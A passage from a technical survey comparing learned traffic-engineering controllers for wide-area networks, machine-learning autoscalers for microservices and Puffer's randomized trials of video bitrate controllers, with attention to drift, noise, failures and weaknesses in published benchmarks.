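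*FIGRET* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) keeps DOTE's network but adds a second term to its training goal to handle rare traffic surges. The term penalizes splits that leave one path heavily exposed to a jump in a pair's traffic, and the penalty is larger for pairs whose past traffic was volatile. The paper's example has three sites, A, B and C, joined by links of capacity 2. The demands from A to B, A to C and B to C are normally 1 each, and any one of them may jump to 4.

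| Split | MLU normally | MLU if A to B or A to C jumps | MLU if B to C jumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic on direct links | 0.50 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Every demand half direct, half through the third site | 0.75 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Only B to C spread out, 62.5% direct | 0.69 | 2.19 | 1.25 |

If only the demand from B to C ever jumps, the last split beats the even split both in normal traffic and during a burst. But if the demand from A to B jumps, the last split is the worst of the three.

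HARP, published by another group in 2024, and Geminet are both designed for networks whose links and sites change. DOTE's neural network has a fixed number of inputs and outputs and does not take link capacities as input, so it learns to handle only the network it was trained on. HARP computes a description of each path from the links along it, then repeatedly adjusts that path's share of the traffic.

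*Geminet* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) simplifies this by giving each link a congestion price. A very small neural network takes a link's load, its capacity and the current MLU as input, and raises or lowers the price. Geminet then moves each site pair's traffic toward its lowest-priced paths, and repeats the cycle a fixed number of times. In the two-link example, the price of Y would rise until enough of pair 1's traffic had moved to X. Because Geminet uses the same small network for every link, it can run on a topology of any size. On a topology with 754 sites, training took more than 80 gibibytes of graphics memory for HARP and less than 10 for Geminet.

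In *LMTE*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a pretrained large language model, hoping that its general training will help with unfamiliar conditions. They use the first eight layers of Llama 3 8B unchanged. Small trained networks convert the topology and recent traffic into vectors that the language model can process, and a text prompt describes the network and any known failures. Another small trained network turns the language model's output into split ratios. The training goal is the same as DOTE's.

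| System | Demands it receives | Receives link capacities | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOTE | Last 12 matrices | No | Trains directly on the resulting MLU |
| FIGRET | Recent matrices | No | Adds protection for volatile pairs |
| Teal | Current matrix | Yes | Replaces a slow solver |
| HARP | Current or forecast matrix | Yes | Adjusts each path's share repeatedly |
| Geminet | Current or forecast matrix | Yes | Adjusts a price for each link repeatedly |
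| LMTE | Last 12 matrices | Yes | Builds on a frozen language model |

### Noise, drift and old training data

Perry and colleagues tested DOTE against noise by multiplying each demand in the GÉANT test data by its own random factor. The average gap to the oracle was 2% for factors within 10% of 1, 2.9% within 25% and 3.8% within 35%. In the 35% case, the gap was 13% at the 90th percentile and 28% at the 99th, so some intervals had a much fuller link than necessary despite the low average gap.

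This is a mild test because independent changes in demand largely cancel out, whereas a real surge can raise many demands at once. For example, if a link carries 100 equal demands and each varies at random by up to 35%, their total typically changes by about 2%.

For slower change, they left DOTE alone for four weeks after training. These are its average weekly gaps to the oracle, in percent, with eight paths for each pair of sites:

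| Network and goal | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GÉANT, lowest MLU | 1.4 | 2.7 | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| Abilene, lowest MLU | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| GÉANT, most total flow | 4.9 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 4.8 |
| Abilene, most total flow | 1.6 | 2.1 | 3.9 | 6.2 |

Perry and colleagues conclude that retraining once a month could be enough. Their MLU results support this, but for total flow on Abilene, the gap nearly quadrupled and was still rising when the test ended.

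Yuan and colleagues trained LMTE and FIGRET on the first, second or third quarter of a recording and tested them on its last 15%. The table gives the percentage loss in performance compared with training on the first three quarters together.

| Network | System | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene | LMTE | 6.9 | 4.7 | 3.8 |
| Abilene | FIGRET | 10.5 | 7.6 | 8.5 |
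| CERNET (China) | LMTE | 7.8 | 6.5 | 3.2 |
| CERNET (China) | FIGRET | 10.6 | 9.1 | 16.7 |
| GÉANT | LMTE | 15.3 | 16.7 | 2.5 |
| GÉANT | FIGRET | 20.8 | 30.6 | 5.8 |

LMTE lost less performance than FIGRET in all nine comparisons. Its loss stayed under 10% except on GÉANT, where it lost more than 15% when trained on either of the two older quarters. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to very uneven data.

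Each of these models also had only a third of the usual training data, so the losses reflect both the age of the data and its amount. Comparing one quarter with another removes the difference in amount, and on GÉANT age clearly mattered. On a four-month recording like the one Perry and colleagues used, the third quarter ends about 12 days before the test period, the second about six weeks before it and the first about ten weeks. DOTE's four-week test on the same network was too short to include such a change. Age doesn't explain all the losses, though, since FIGRET did worse on CERNET when trained on the newest quarter than on the oldest.

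### Large fluctuations and bursts

The most severe noise test in the *Teal* study adds random noise to each demand, with 2, 5, 10 or 20 times the variance of that demand's normal changes from one interval to the next. At 20 times the variance, the noise is typically only about 4.5 times as large as those normal changes.

Teal's developers measured the share of demand that each method satisfied. Teal satisfied the most up to a factor of 10. At 20 it fell 2.3% behind LP-top, which uses a standard solver for only the largest 10% of demands, but it stayed 6% to 15% ahead of two other fast approximations. The developers also spread traffic more evenly, cutting the share from the top 10% of demands in steps from 88.4% to 20%. Teal stayed ahead throughout, while LP-top, which relies on a few demands making up most of the traffic, lost about 10%.

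These tests are easier for Teal than they would be for DOTE, because Teal receives the current demand matrix, noise included, and only has to route unfamiliar values, while DOTE has to choose its split before it sees the demand. The scoring also counts computing time against each method, since old routes stay in use until new ones are ready. On a network of 754 sites, an exact solver took nearly ten minutes and satisfied less demand than Teal. With computing time left out, Teal fell 4.8% short of that solver. Teal's developers acknowledge that it gets this close by essentially "overfitting" the topology, capacities and demand distribution, and that what it learned may not carry over to very different demands.

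Yuan and colleagues ran a similar noise test with factors of up to 30 and found that LMTE's performance dropped by no more than 5%. FIGRET was about as stable, but the classical forecast-and-solve method's performance dropped far more.

The best evidence on real bursts comes from comparing FIGRET with DOTE on recorded traffic. On two networks with volatile demand, Liu and colleagues found that FIGRET had 41% and 53.9% fewer severe congestion events than DOTE, and its average MLU was 4.5% and 5.3% lower. On networks with stable traffic, it did at least as well as DOTE. The bursts in these tests come from pairs with a history of volatility. A pair that has always been quiet gets little protection, as in the last row of the three-site example.

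### Failures and changed capacities

Suppose link X in the two-link example loses half its capacity while demands stay at 12 and 4. The old split still puts 8 units on X, which can now carry only 5, so the MLU is 1.6. The best split would move some traffic to Y and lower the MLU to 1.07. A controller that never receives the capacities has no basis for changing its split.

DOTE handles complete failures with a fixed rule outside the neural network. If a source-destination pair splits its traffic 60%, 30% and 10% over three paths and the first fails, the other two take 75% and 25%. Perry and colleagues tested this on 1,700 random failure cases on Microsoft's WAN, with up to 20 links down at once. In many cases DOTE beat the classical method, even a version of it that knew beforehand which links would fail. They conclude that errors in forecasting demand did more damage than the failures.

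The Geminet study by Liu and colleagues was less favorable to DOTE. Geminet and HARP both beat it on GÉANT with one, two or three failed links. They treat a failure as a drop in capacity and compute a new traffic split instead of scaling up the old one. However, the researchers gave every system the exact current traffic matrix in this test, which removed the need for forecasting, where DOTE has its advantage.

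Liu and colleagues then reintroduced the need to forecast demand, using traffic from a Meta data center. Geminet and HARP received forecasts, while DOTE and FIGRET worked from past traffic. DOTE and FIGRET did better than Geminet and HARP when capacities were fixed, but much worse than before when capacities changed. No system in these tests was best at handling both unpredictable demand and a changing network, so the better design depends on which is the operator's main problem. Liu and colleagues note that combining the two designs is hard because the repeated adjustments in Geminet and HARP need accurate demands.

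DOTE can also fail when the network itself has not changed. When Liu and colleagues shuffled the order of each pair's listed paths, DOTE's performance dropped badly, while Geminet and HARP were unaffected. An operator could cause the same drop by updating the software that computes the paths.

Even the adaptable systems perform worse when the network changes enough. On a version of GÉANT whose sites, links and capacities changed over time, Geminet's maximum link utilization (MLU) averaged 1.12 times the optimum and HARP's averaged 1.14 times. Both did noticeably worse when Liu and colleagues trained them on GÉANT and ran them on a completely different network.

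Teal's failure tests mostly measure speed. With 50 to 200 links down on a topology of 1,739 sites, Teal satisfied 6% to 8% more demand than LP-top. Teal computed new routes in under a second, while LP-top took 191 seconds and kept sending traffic to failed links in the meantime. On a small network, where every method is fast, Teal did about as well as most of the other methods.

### Demands far from the training data

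Adding noise to recorded demands produces traffic that may never occur. *Stable and Fault-Tolerant Decentralized Traffic Engineering* (Devraj, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2025) instead selects the real demands that least resemble the training data. The paper's own system, Symphony, has no trained model. It is for cloud WANs that operators have divided among several independent controllers so that one faulty controller can't bring down the whole network. The controllers measure demand separately and get slightly different values, and a linear program can turn a small difference in its input into a very different routing plan. Symphony adds a small penalty, λ Σ uₑ², to the solver's objective, where uₑ is the utilization of link e, so that the best plan changes gradually as demands change.

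Devraj and colleagues compared Symphony with DOTE on six months of traffic from a large provider's WAN. They trained DOTE on 300 consecutive traffic matrices from the first quarter of the period, after making small random changes to them. One test used 100 later matrices drawn at random, and the other used later matrices that differed most from the training data. When the goal was to minimize maximum link utilization, DOTE did about as well as Symphony on the random matrices and worse on the most different ones. When the goal was to maximize total flow, DOTE did worse than Symphony even on the random matrices.

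DOTE was trained on only 300 consecutive matrices in this comparison, whereas Perry and colleagues used recordings of tens of thousands. If the provider recorded one matrix every five minutes, 300 cover about a day, so the model may never have seen a weekend. The result shows that DOTE can fall behind a solver on real traffic unlike its training data, but the size of the gap is weak evidence of how a well-trained version would perform. A later section covers other researchers' use of search programs to look for the worst inputs for DOTE, Teal and LMTE.

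### What limits these comparisons

Almost all the public evidence on real traffic comes from a few recordings. The GÉANT recording, public since at least 2006, was used to test DOTE, FIGRET, Geminet, LMTE and Symphony. The HARP team's data are not public, so Liu and colleagues had to construct a changing version of GÉANT. Microsoft's traffic is more relevant to a cloud operator, but outsiders can't rerun the tests that use it, and the Microsoft data in the Teal study cover only 20 days.

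For large networks, most of these studies generate demands with a gravity model, which makes the traffic between two sites proportional to the product of their sizes. This traffic is too easy a test. On two synthetic networks, DOTE's average gap to the oracle was about 0.5%, and noise of up to 35% raised it only to about 0.6%. With the same noise, the gap on GÉANT was 3.8%. Yuan and colleagues made their synthetic demands harder by adding trends, cycles and noise, but they chose how much of each to add.

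Each team also chose which changes to test, usually ones its design was meant to handle. Liu and colleagues varied capacities and path order, which Geminet was built to handle. Yuan and colleagues trained LMTE with simulated failures and bursts in 10% of cases, and they describe this step only for LMTE. They reported that LMTE beat FIGRET by up to 19% under failures, but some of that lead may come from training on simulated failures and bursts rather than from the language model.

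Competing systems often perform worse in these tests than they would if their own developers ran them. Yuan and colleagues saw DOTE and FIGRET behave strangely on CERNET and suspected overfitting, but poor tuning could cause the same behavior. In the Geminet study, Liu and colleagues say that their version of another system, RedTE, may fall short of its best performance. Agreement between rival teams is therefore stronger evidence than any single ranking. For example, the Geminet and Symphony studies both found that DOTE weakens when conditions move away from its training data, although its own developers found it robust.

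### Retraining more often

Operators might avoid most of these problems by retraining often, if training is fast enough. Perry and colleagues needed 20 to 40 minutes to train on the small networks and 10 hours on Microsoft's WAN, so an operator could install a new model every day. Teal's developers estimate that retraining after a permanent change takes 6 to 10 hours. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Traffic Engineering in Large-scale Networks with Generalizable Graph Neural Networks*, saying that Teal needs more than a week on a large topology. Liu and colleagues measured about 8 hours for 754 sites, which supports the lower figure, at least at that size.

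Daily retraining handles gradual drift well, and DOTE's four-week results suggest that it would leave a wide margin. It works less well when the network itself changes. Liu and colleagues point out that a new site or set of paths changes the number of inputs or outputs DOTE needs, so the old model stops working at once. They cite the HARP team's finding of tens of different topologies within a few weeks on a working WAN. If 30 such changes in four weeks each required 10 hours of training, DOTE would have no usable model for almost half the time, and the operator would have to use the slow solver during those periods.

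Collecting training data on new conditions also takes time. At one traffic matrix every five minutes, a full day adds only 288 examples, and a surge may be over within the hour. Retraining doesn't change the model's objective either. In the two-link example, DOTE retrained every night on traffic that surges in one interval out of ten would still choose the two-thirds split, because that split has the lowest average MLU.

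## Benchmark tests of microservice resource controllers under changing load

Keeping up with retraining is even harder in microservices, because developers change applications far more often than operators change networks. Hua, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Humas*, followed 50 large services at a video-streaming company from August to October 2022 and counted 922 version upgrades, about 11 a day. An upgrade can change how much CPU each request needs. It can also change the call graph (which services call which), and so move load onto services whose own code has not changed.

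Load also follows a daily cycle in most services, and some get sudden spikes. The mix of requests can change while the total stays level. Deshpande, Yadwadkar and Arun (2026) point out in *Agar* that a shift toward one kind of request sends load down a different chain of services and can move the bottleneck. Hardware also varies within a data center. The one that Hua and colleagues studied had 34 types of machine, and 84% of the 50 services used between 0.5% and 25% more CPU on the older of its two main processor models.

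A controller also has to divide CPU correctly among the services. Hossen, Islam and Ahmed (2022), in *Practical Efficient Microservice Autoscaling with QoS Assurance*, kept the total CPU of three test applications constant and randomly changed how the services shared it. Response times in the three applications rose by up to 44%, 91% and 256%.

### The Kubernetes rule

The rule-based autoscaler in Kubernetes is the usual baseline in these tests. It handles each service separately. Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling*, the official documentation, gives this formula, in which ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up:

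desired copies = ⌈current copies × current metric / target metric⌉

The metric is usually CPU utilization, the percentage of their requested CPU that the copies use. Suppose a service runs 4 copies at 90% with a target of 70%. The formula gives 4 × 90 / 70 = 5.14, which the autoscaler rounds up to 6 copies. Under the same load, each copy then runs at 60%, and 6 × 60 / 70 is again 5.14, so the number stays at 6.

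The rule ignores differences of less than 10% from the target. It adds copies quickly but removes them slowly, because it uses the highest number it has calculated in the past five minutes. If utilization in the example fell to 30%, the formula would give 3 copies, but the service would keep 6 for another five minutes.

The rule treats each service separately, so it can scale the wrong one. In a test by Deshpande and colleagues, the workers of a front-end service kept using CPU while they waited for a slow service behind them. The rule raised the front end to about 18 copies but added only one copy of the slow service. The latency of the slowest 5% of requests rose to about 6 seconds.

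### FIRM: find the culprit, then set its resources

Qiu, Banerjee and colleagues (2020), in *FIRM*, built a learned controller that looks for the responsible service first. It works in three steps:

1. FIRM follows requests through the application and finds each one's critical path, the chain of calls that determines its total response time.
2. For every service on that path it computes how closely the service's latency tracks the total, and the ratio of its 99th-percentile latency to its median, which is high when requests are queueing. A small trained classifier uses the two numbers to decide whether the service is a culprit.
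3. A reinforcement-learning model sets each culprit's limits on CPU time, memory bandwidth, processor cache, disk bandwidth and network bandwidth, within fixed bounds (a simple form of the limits on action that a later section covers). If the machine has no more to give, FIRM starts another copy elsewhere.

The classifier is there because adding resources to the slowest service is often not the best fix. In a social-network test application, the service that assembles posts had the highest typical latency, but adding copies of it helped little. It helped more to add copies of the text service, whose latency was lower but more variable.

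The model's reward for a service is

r = 5α × (latency limit / current latency) + (1 − α) × Σ (use / limit)

where the sum covers the five resources and α sets how much speed matters relative to thrift. A fixed rule would struggle here because the best remedy depends on the load. At 500 requests per second, Qiu and colleagues found that giving an existing copy more resources beat adding a copy, whether CPU or memory bandwidth was scarce. At 1,500 requests per second, adding a copy was better when CPU was scarce and worse when memory bandwidth was.

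FIRM needs many SLO violations to learn from, so Qiu and colleagues caused them deliberately. A program injected seven kinds of disturbance, including load spikes, network delay and competition for memory bandwidth, choosing the type and strength at random about every three seconds. They trained the model on Train-Ticket, a ticket-booking application, then tested FIRM on three other applications under the same kinds of disturbance. FIRM had up to 16 times fewer SLO violations than the Kubernetes autoscaler and requested 29% to 62% less CPU.

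This is good evidence that a policy can carry over to unfamiliar software. The margin over Kubernetes is less informative because the same program generated the disruptions in training and in testing, and some of them, such as competition for memory bandwidth, barely affect CPU utilization, the only metric the baseline used. The Kubernetes rule can use several metrics at once, and better ones might have narrowed the gap.

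For about the first 900 training rounds, roughly half an hour, the model was no better than the Kubernetes autoscaler. Training a general model took about 15,000 rounds, or more than seven hours. Adapting an already trained model to one service took about an hour.

### Autothrottle: local rules under a learned target

Wang and colleagues gave the learned part of Autothrottle a much smaller job. Each service has a local rule that measures throttling, the share of 100-millisecond periods in which the service used up its CPU quota and had to stop. The rule compares the share over the last ten periods with a target. If the share is more than three times the target, the rule multiplies the quota by

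1 + share − 3 × target

Suppose a service has a quota of 2 cores and a throttling target of 0.10, and it ran out of CPU in 6 of the last 10 periods. Its throttled share of 0.6 is more than three times the target, so the rule multiplies the quota by 1.3, to 2.6 cores. When throttling is low, the rule cuts the quota to a little above the service's recent peak use, and quickly reverses the cut if throttling returns.

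The learned part uses the request rate to pick two targets, one for the services that use the most CPU and one for the rest. Each target has nine possible values, so there are only 81 combinations. This part learns while the application runs, by trying combinations and recording the CPU used and any SLO violations.

Wang and colleagues tested Autothrottle on three applications with 17 to 68 services, using one-hour recordings of four load patterns: a daily cycle, steady, noisy and bursty. They tuned the Kubernetes baselines much more thoroughly than most studies do, trying nine utilization targets for each combination of application and pattern. The best target ranged from 40% to 80%. Autothrottle met the SLO with up to 26% less CPU than the best Kubernetes baseline on two applications, and with up to 7% less on the third, where a request passes through only about three services.

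Sinan, a competing learned controller that predicts from the whole application's state whether an allocation will violate the SLO, used more CPU than either Kubernetes version in all 12 comparisons. Wang and colleagues trained it for more than 20 hours and matched its published accuracy. They attribute its higher CPU use to the remaining prediction errors and its coarse adjustments, though Sinan's own developers might have tuned it better.

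The change of load in these one-hour tests was fairly mild, because Autothrottle had first run for 12 hours on a different recording with a daily cycle and the same range of request rates. The tests therefore had new load patterns but few new request rates. During the first six of those 12 hours, Autothrottle tried combinations of settings at random, and latency could exceed the SLO.

A longer test replayed 21 days of load from a cloud provider on the social-network application. Wang and colleagues trained Autothrottle on the first day and spent 24 working hours tuning the Kubernetes target. Over the whole period, the Kubernetes autoscaler violated the hourly SLO 71 times, while Autothrottle violated it 5 times and used 12 fewer cores on average. Autothrottle's violations came in hours when the load jumped between zero and about 400 requests per second, unlike any earlier load.

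In separate tests, the local rules used a fixed target chosen for 300 requests per second. They kept latency within the limit when the rate varied between 150 and 450, but not when it varied more widely. At a steady 700 requests per second, more than the cluster could serve in time, every controller exceeded the 200-millisecond limit. The 99th-percentile latency was 452 milliseconds with Autothrottle, and 551 and 600 with the two Kubernetes versions.

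### Acting on uncertain forecasts

FIRM and Autothrottle mostly react to what has just happened. *SLO-Scaler* describes a controller that forecasts latency and accounts for the forecast's uncertainty. Its neural network makes 30 forecasts for each service, each with a random tenth of its internal connections switched off. The controller uses the share of forecasts above the latency limit as the probability of a violation, and a standard formula converts that share into a 90% interval.

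If 24 of the 30 forecasts exceed the limit, the interval runs from about 0.65 to 0.89. Its lower end is above the 0.6 threshold, so the controller adds copies in proportion to the expected load. If 18 exceed it, the interval is about 0.45 to 0.73, and the controller adds one copy. It removes a copy only when the upper end has stayed below 0.2 for three checks in a row. The controller adds copies only to services it identifies as bottlenecks.

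The test was an hour of traffic on a 12-service application, with one 14-minute burst at three times the normal load:

| Controller | Requests or time in violation | Average copies | Scaling actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes rule, 60% target | 15.3% | 4.8 | 87 |
| Neural forecast without uncertainty | 9.4% | 3.9 | 58 |
| SLO-Scaler with its uncertainty part removed | 8.5% | 3.5 | 61 |
| SLO-Scaler | 6.7% | 3.2 | 36 |

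The uncertainty part therefore reduced violations from 8.5% to 6.7% and scaling actions from 61 to 36. These figures are averages over repeated runs, reported without a measure of spread, so the smaller differences may be partly due to chance. The Kubernetes target also stayed at 60%, although the best target in Autothrottle's tests varied widely.

The method may be least reliable when conditions change most. Its developers acknowledge that it can underestimate uncertainty when the environment is changing, and that finding the bottleneck depends on a fairly stable call graph. Software updates can disrupt both the uncertainty estimates and the search for the bottleneck.

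### RLScale-Bench: six algorithms against one rule

In each of these comparisons, a team tested its own controller. *When Does Deep RL Beat Calibrated Baselines?* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) instead compares six standard reinforcement-learning algorithms with the Kubernetes rule in a simulated benchmark called RLScale-Bench. Every 15 seconds, a controller receives one service's CPU and memory use, request rate, latency, error rate and number of copies. It then adds or removes one or two copies, or leaves the number unchanged, staying between 1 and 10 copies.

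PPO, DQN and A2C choose directly among these five actions. SAC, TD3 and DDPG output a number between −1 and 1, which the benchmark converts into one of the five. At every step, the reward falls by 0.01 for each running copy and by 1 for a violation, so one violation lowers the reward as much as running 100 copies for 15 seconds.

Zhang and colleagues trained each algorithm five times, from different random starting points, for 50,000 steps on one load pattern. They called it "variable", a random walk between 30 and 250 requests per minute. They then ran the trained policies, without retraining, on that pattern and five others:

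- constant, at about 100 requests per minute
- periodic, a 10-minute cycle between 50 and 200
- bursty, with random spikes between 50 and 300
- ramp, a steady rise from 50 to 250
- flash, a sudden jump from 80 to 240 and back

Each cell below gives the average number of SLO violations and, in brackets, the cost in thousandths of a dollar.

| Controller | Constant | Periodic | Variable | Bursty | Ramp | Flash |
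|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes rule, 70% target | 0.0 (2.2) | 0.0 (2.5) | 10.8 (3.2) | 30.0 (2.5) | 0.0 (3.3) | 15.0 (2.1) |
| PPO | 0.0 (3.1) | 0.0 (3.4) | 12.6 (3.6) | 13.7 (3.1) | 0.0 (3.9) | 19.1 (3.0) |
| DQN | 0.1 (3.1) | 5.3 (3.4) | 31.2 (3.6) | 17.4 (2.9) | 6.1 (3.9) | 32.5 (3.1) |
| A2C | 0.0 (3.2) | 0.1 (3.6) | 12.9 (4.2) | 12.4 (3.8) | 0.2 (3.7) | 23.3 (3.6) |
| SAC | 0.0 (3.6) | 0.0 (4.0) | 1.9 (4.1) | 8.1 (3.7) | 0.0 (4.3) | 18.9 (3.9) |
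| TD3 | 0.5 (5.2) | 452.1 (5.2) | 475.2 (5.2) | 75.0 (5.2) | 593.2 (5.2) | 180.0 (5.2) |
| DDPG | 0.9 (1.1) | 753.5 (1.1) | 791.9 (1.1) | 125.0 (1.1) | 988.6 (1.1) | 300.0 (1.1) |
| Random actions | 0.1 (5.9) | 152.3 (5.9) | 115.7 (5.9) | 33.4 (5.9) | 216.2 (5.9) | 68.8 (5.9) |

TD3 and DDPG were unusable. DDPG ran a single copy whatever the load in all five trainings. TD3's averages are consistent with three trainings that did the same and two that always ran close to the maximum of ten copies. Zhang and colleagues blame the conversion from a continuous number to five actions, because small changes in the output usually leave the action unchanged and give the algorithm nothing to learn from. But SAC uses the same conversion and had the fewest violations of any learned controller on bursty and variable load, so the conversion can't be the whole explanation. Zhang and colleagues also suggest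 that 50,000 steps may be too few.

Among the five usable controllers, the Kubernetes rule was cheapest on all six patterns and had no violations on three of them. On bursty load, the only pattern that goes above the training range, it had 30.0 violations, against 13.7 for PPO, which cost 24% more, and 8.1 for SAC, which cost 48% more. Although the rule is not trained, it had the most violations of the five on this pattern.

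The learned controllers' results depended heavily on the random starting point. Over five trainings, SAC averaged 8.1 violations on bursty load, with a standard deviation of 7.5, and 18.9 on flash load, with a standard deviation of 24.6. An operator who trained SAC once could therefore get a controller much better or worse than the average.

Zhang and colleagues describe their baseline rule as calibrated, but they ran it only at the standard 70% CPU target. In the simulator, a copy's CPU utilization is 5% plus 0.7 percentage points for each request per minute it handles, so a 70% target gives each copy about 93 requests per minute and a 50% target would give it about 64. The lower target would raise the rule's cost by roughly 44%, to about what SAC spent on bursty load, and would leave more spare capacity for spikes. It is therefore unclear from these results whether SAC beat the rule because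 of what it learned or because it ran more copies.

The violation counts need checking. Zhang and colleagues define a violation as a step in which latency or errors exceed the limit, and each run has 240 steps, so counts such as 988.6 are impossible. The rule's count of 10.8 on variable load can't be right either, because five runs with no variation would average to a whole number. If the runs were about 1,000 steps long, the rule's 30 violations on bursty load would cover about 3% of steps instead of 12.5%.

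The costs don't match the stated price of one cent per copy per step, at which even one copy would cost $2.40 per run, but they do seem proportional to the number of copies. DDPG always ran one copy and cost 1.1, so the rule's cost of 2.5 on bursty load suggests it ran about 2.3 copies on average. Comparisons between controllers are probably more reliable than the absolute values, although the text also contradicts the results in places. For example, the abstract ranks the rule behind the best learned controllers on flash load, where the rule had the fewest violations.

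Even with correct numbers, this simulation covers only one service, so it can't show what happens when scaling one service moves the bottleneck to another. FIRM's classifier and Autothrottle's two levels are designed to handle this problem.

### What a test cluster captures

FIRM, Autothrottle and SLO-Scaler ran on real machines, so their tests can show that a controller handles delayed and misleading feedback, which a replay of recorded CPU use would not include. Handling this feedback is the hardest part of controlling resources in a stable application.

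The benchmark applications have only 12 to 68 services, while companies may run hundreds or thousands. The test clusters also run unusually little other work. Qiu and colleagues switched off all other users' work to make their results repeatable, so competition for resources came only from their own program. Wang and colleagues kept the mix of request types fixed in every test, though they note that the mix matters.

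A controller can also do well on the four load patterns in a test and fail on a fifth. A later section covers SANJESH, a tool that searches for inputs that make a cloud provider's virtual machine allocator perform badly.

None of the cluster tests described so far replaced the application's code during a run. The best evidence on updates comes from production recordings.

### Drift after software updates

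In the recordings Hua and colleagues studied, upgrades changed the CPU needed per request by −77% to +106%. About 64% of upgrades changed it by more than 5%, and increases were somewhat more common than decreases. One change to a payment feature raised CPU use by 11%. Capacity planning that ignored this increase would have let utilization reach about 70% at peak and raised tail latency by about 22%.

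Some controllers retrain whenever developers announce an upgrade, which requires reliable announcements from every team and wastes effort on the roughly one-third of upgrades that change little. Others retrain on a fixed schedule. Hua and colleagues' controller, Humas, checks for changes itself. Every eight hours it compares the relationship between load and CPU use over the latest 48 hours with the one it recorded at the last confirmed change. To test whether the difference is too large to be chance, it pools the two sets of data, randomly splits the pool in half 100 times, and measures how much the halves differ each time. If the real difference is larger than 95% of these, the check raises an alarm. After three alarms in a row, Humas treats the drift as confirmed and retrains on the newer data.

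In a test with 840 upgrades, Humas reported 870 drifts, of which 793 matched an upgrade, so 91% of its reports were correct and it caught 94% of the upgrades. (The published table swaps these two percentages.) Nearly all the upgrades it missed had changed CPU use by less than 5%.

Hua and colleagues then simulated several controllers on the 50 services:

| Controller or variant | Time with latency above the limit | CPU allocated (cores) |
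|---|---|---|
| Humas | 1.28% | 23,580 |
| Humas, retrained every 2 days instead | 1.66% | 24,112 |
| Humas, retrained every 8 days instead | 1.74% | 24,036 |
| Humas without its correction for mixed hardware | 2.48% | 23,971 |
| A rule based on CPU thresholds | 6.31% | 25,357 |
| The company's actual allocation | 0.85% | 44,283 |

Retraining when drift was detected worked modestly better than retraining on either schedule, and retraining four times as often gained almost nothing. Hua and colleagues explain that a controller retrained on a short schedule also learns from temporary disturbances. Correcting for mixed hardware mattered more than detecting updates. The company's own allocation had the fewest violations but used almost twice as much CPU.

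Drift detection is unavoidably delayed because the third alarm comes 16 hours after the first, so a bad update could cause violations for most of a day before Humas retrains. Hua and colleagues list this as a limitation. The simulation takes CPU use from the recordings and estimates latency from past measurements, so it leaves out the queues and knock-on delays of a real cluster.

Another approach is to reduce the work of retraining. A single model of a whole application can take hours or days to retrain after any part changes. *On Modular Learning of Distributed Systems for Predicting End-to-End Latency* (Liang, Fang and colleagues, 2023) presents Fluxion, which trains a separate model for each service and combines them to predict total latency, so when one service changes, only its model needs updating. On three systems with up to 142 services, Fluxion's average prediction error was up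 to 68% lower than that of single models as the systems changed.

The difficulty with combining many models is that their errors add up. Deshpande and colleagues calculate that with 50 models, each would have to be right about 99.9% of the time for all of them to be right together 95% of the time. Their system, Agar, therefore predicts ranges wide enough to include everything observed so far. For a service with P copies, it expects utilization to be within ε of

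(CPU needed for the current load) / P + β

where β is the utilization that doesn't depend on load. If the load needs 350 points of utilization, the highest safe utilization is 80%, β is 5 and ε is 5, then Agar needs 350 / (80 − 5 − 5) = 5 copies. If the service became erratic and ε grew to 15, it would need 350 / 60, or 6 copies.

Agar retrains a model as soon as one measurement falls outside that model's range, without waiting 16 hours. This happened when Deshpande and colleagues moved two applications from Amazon's cloud to a research cluster, where slower storage exposed performance problems that hadn't appeared before. Agar's weak point is its limit on safe utilization, because it assumes that any level is safe unless it has already seen a violation there. After an update, it may therefore have to cause a violation to discover that the limit has moved.

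PEMA, a controller by Hossen and colleagues, doesn't use a trained model of the application. It starts with more CPU than the services need and gradually reduces the amount, using the measured response time to decide when to stop. It used up to 33% less CPU than rule-based allocation and adapted when the hardware changed. However, its random search sometimes settles on a wasteful allocation, and in a stable application it can't match the best allocation a well-trained model would produce.

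## Randomized trials on a public video service

The tests described so far used networks, traffic or load that researchers had recorded or invented. Yan and colleagues built Puffer, a free website at Stanford University, to compare bitrate controllers over viewers' own internet connections. It streams six American television channels live, since US law lets a nonprofit retransmit broadcast channels without charge. Yan and colleagues recruited viewers through online advertisements and paid some through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs.

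Each time someone opens the player, Puffer picks a controller at random for that session and doesn't reveal which one. The controller runs on the server and chooses among ten versions of each two-second chunk, ranging from about 200 kilobits to 5.5 megabits per second. The player buffers at most 15 seconds of video, compared with 60 in most simulations, so a bad choice leads to a stall sooner. The team publishes data on every chunk's size, picture quality and download time, along with the buffer level and any stalls.

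### The 2019 trial

The main trial ran for about eight months of 2019 and covered 13.1 years of video in 637,189 streams (a stream is one channel watched within a session). These results come from the final version of the study, which Yan and colleagues presented at the NSDI networking conference in 2020:

| Controller | Time stalled | Picture quality (SSIM, dB) | Change in quality between chunks (dB) | Average time on site |
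|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fugu | 0.13% | 16.64 | 0.74 | 33.6 min |
| MPC-HM | 0.22% | 16.61 | 0.79 | 30.8 min |
| Buffer-based control | 0.19% | 16.56 | 1.11 | 32.1 min |
| Pensieve | 0.17% | 16.26 | 1.05 | 31.6 min |
| RobustMPC-HM | 0.12% | 16.01 | 0.98 | 31.0 min |

RobustMPC lowers its estimate of network speed to allow for recent errors, which gave it the fewest stalls and the worst picture quality. MPC-HM plans ahead in the same way but doesn't lower its estimate. Buffer-based control, the oldest and simplest method in the trial, stalled less than MPC-HM at nearly the same quality, and had better picture quality than Pensieve with slightly more stalling. Only Fugu, Yan and colleagues' learned controller, beat buffer-based control on both stalling and picture quality.

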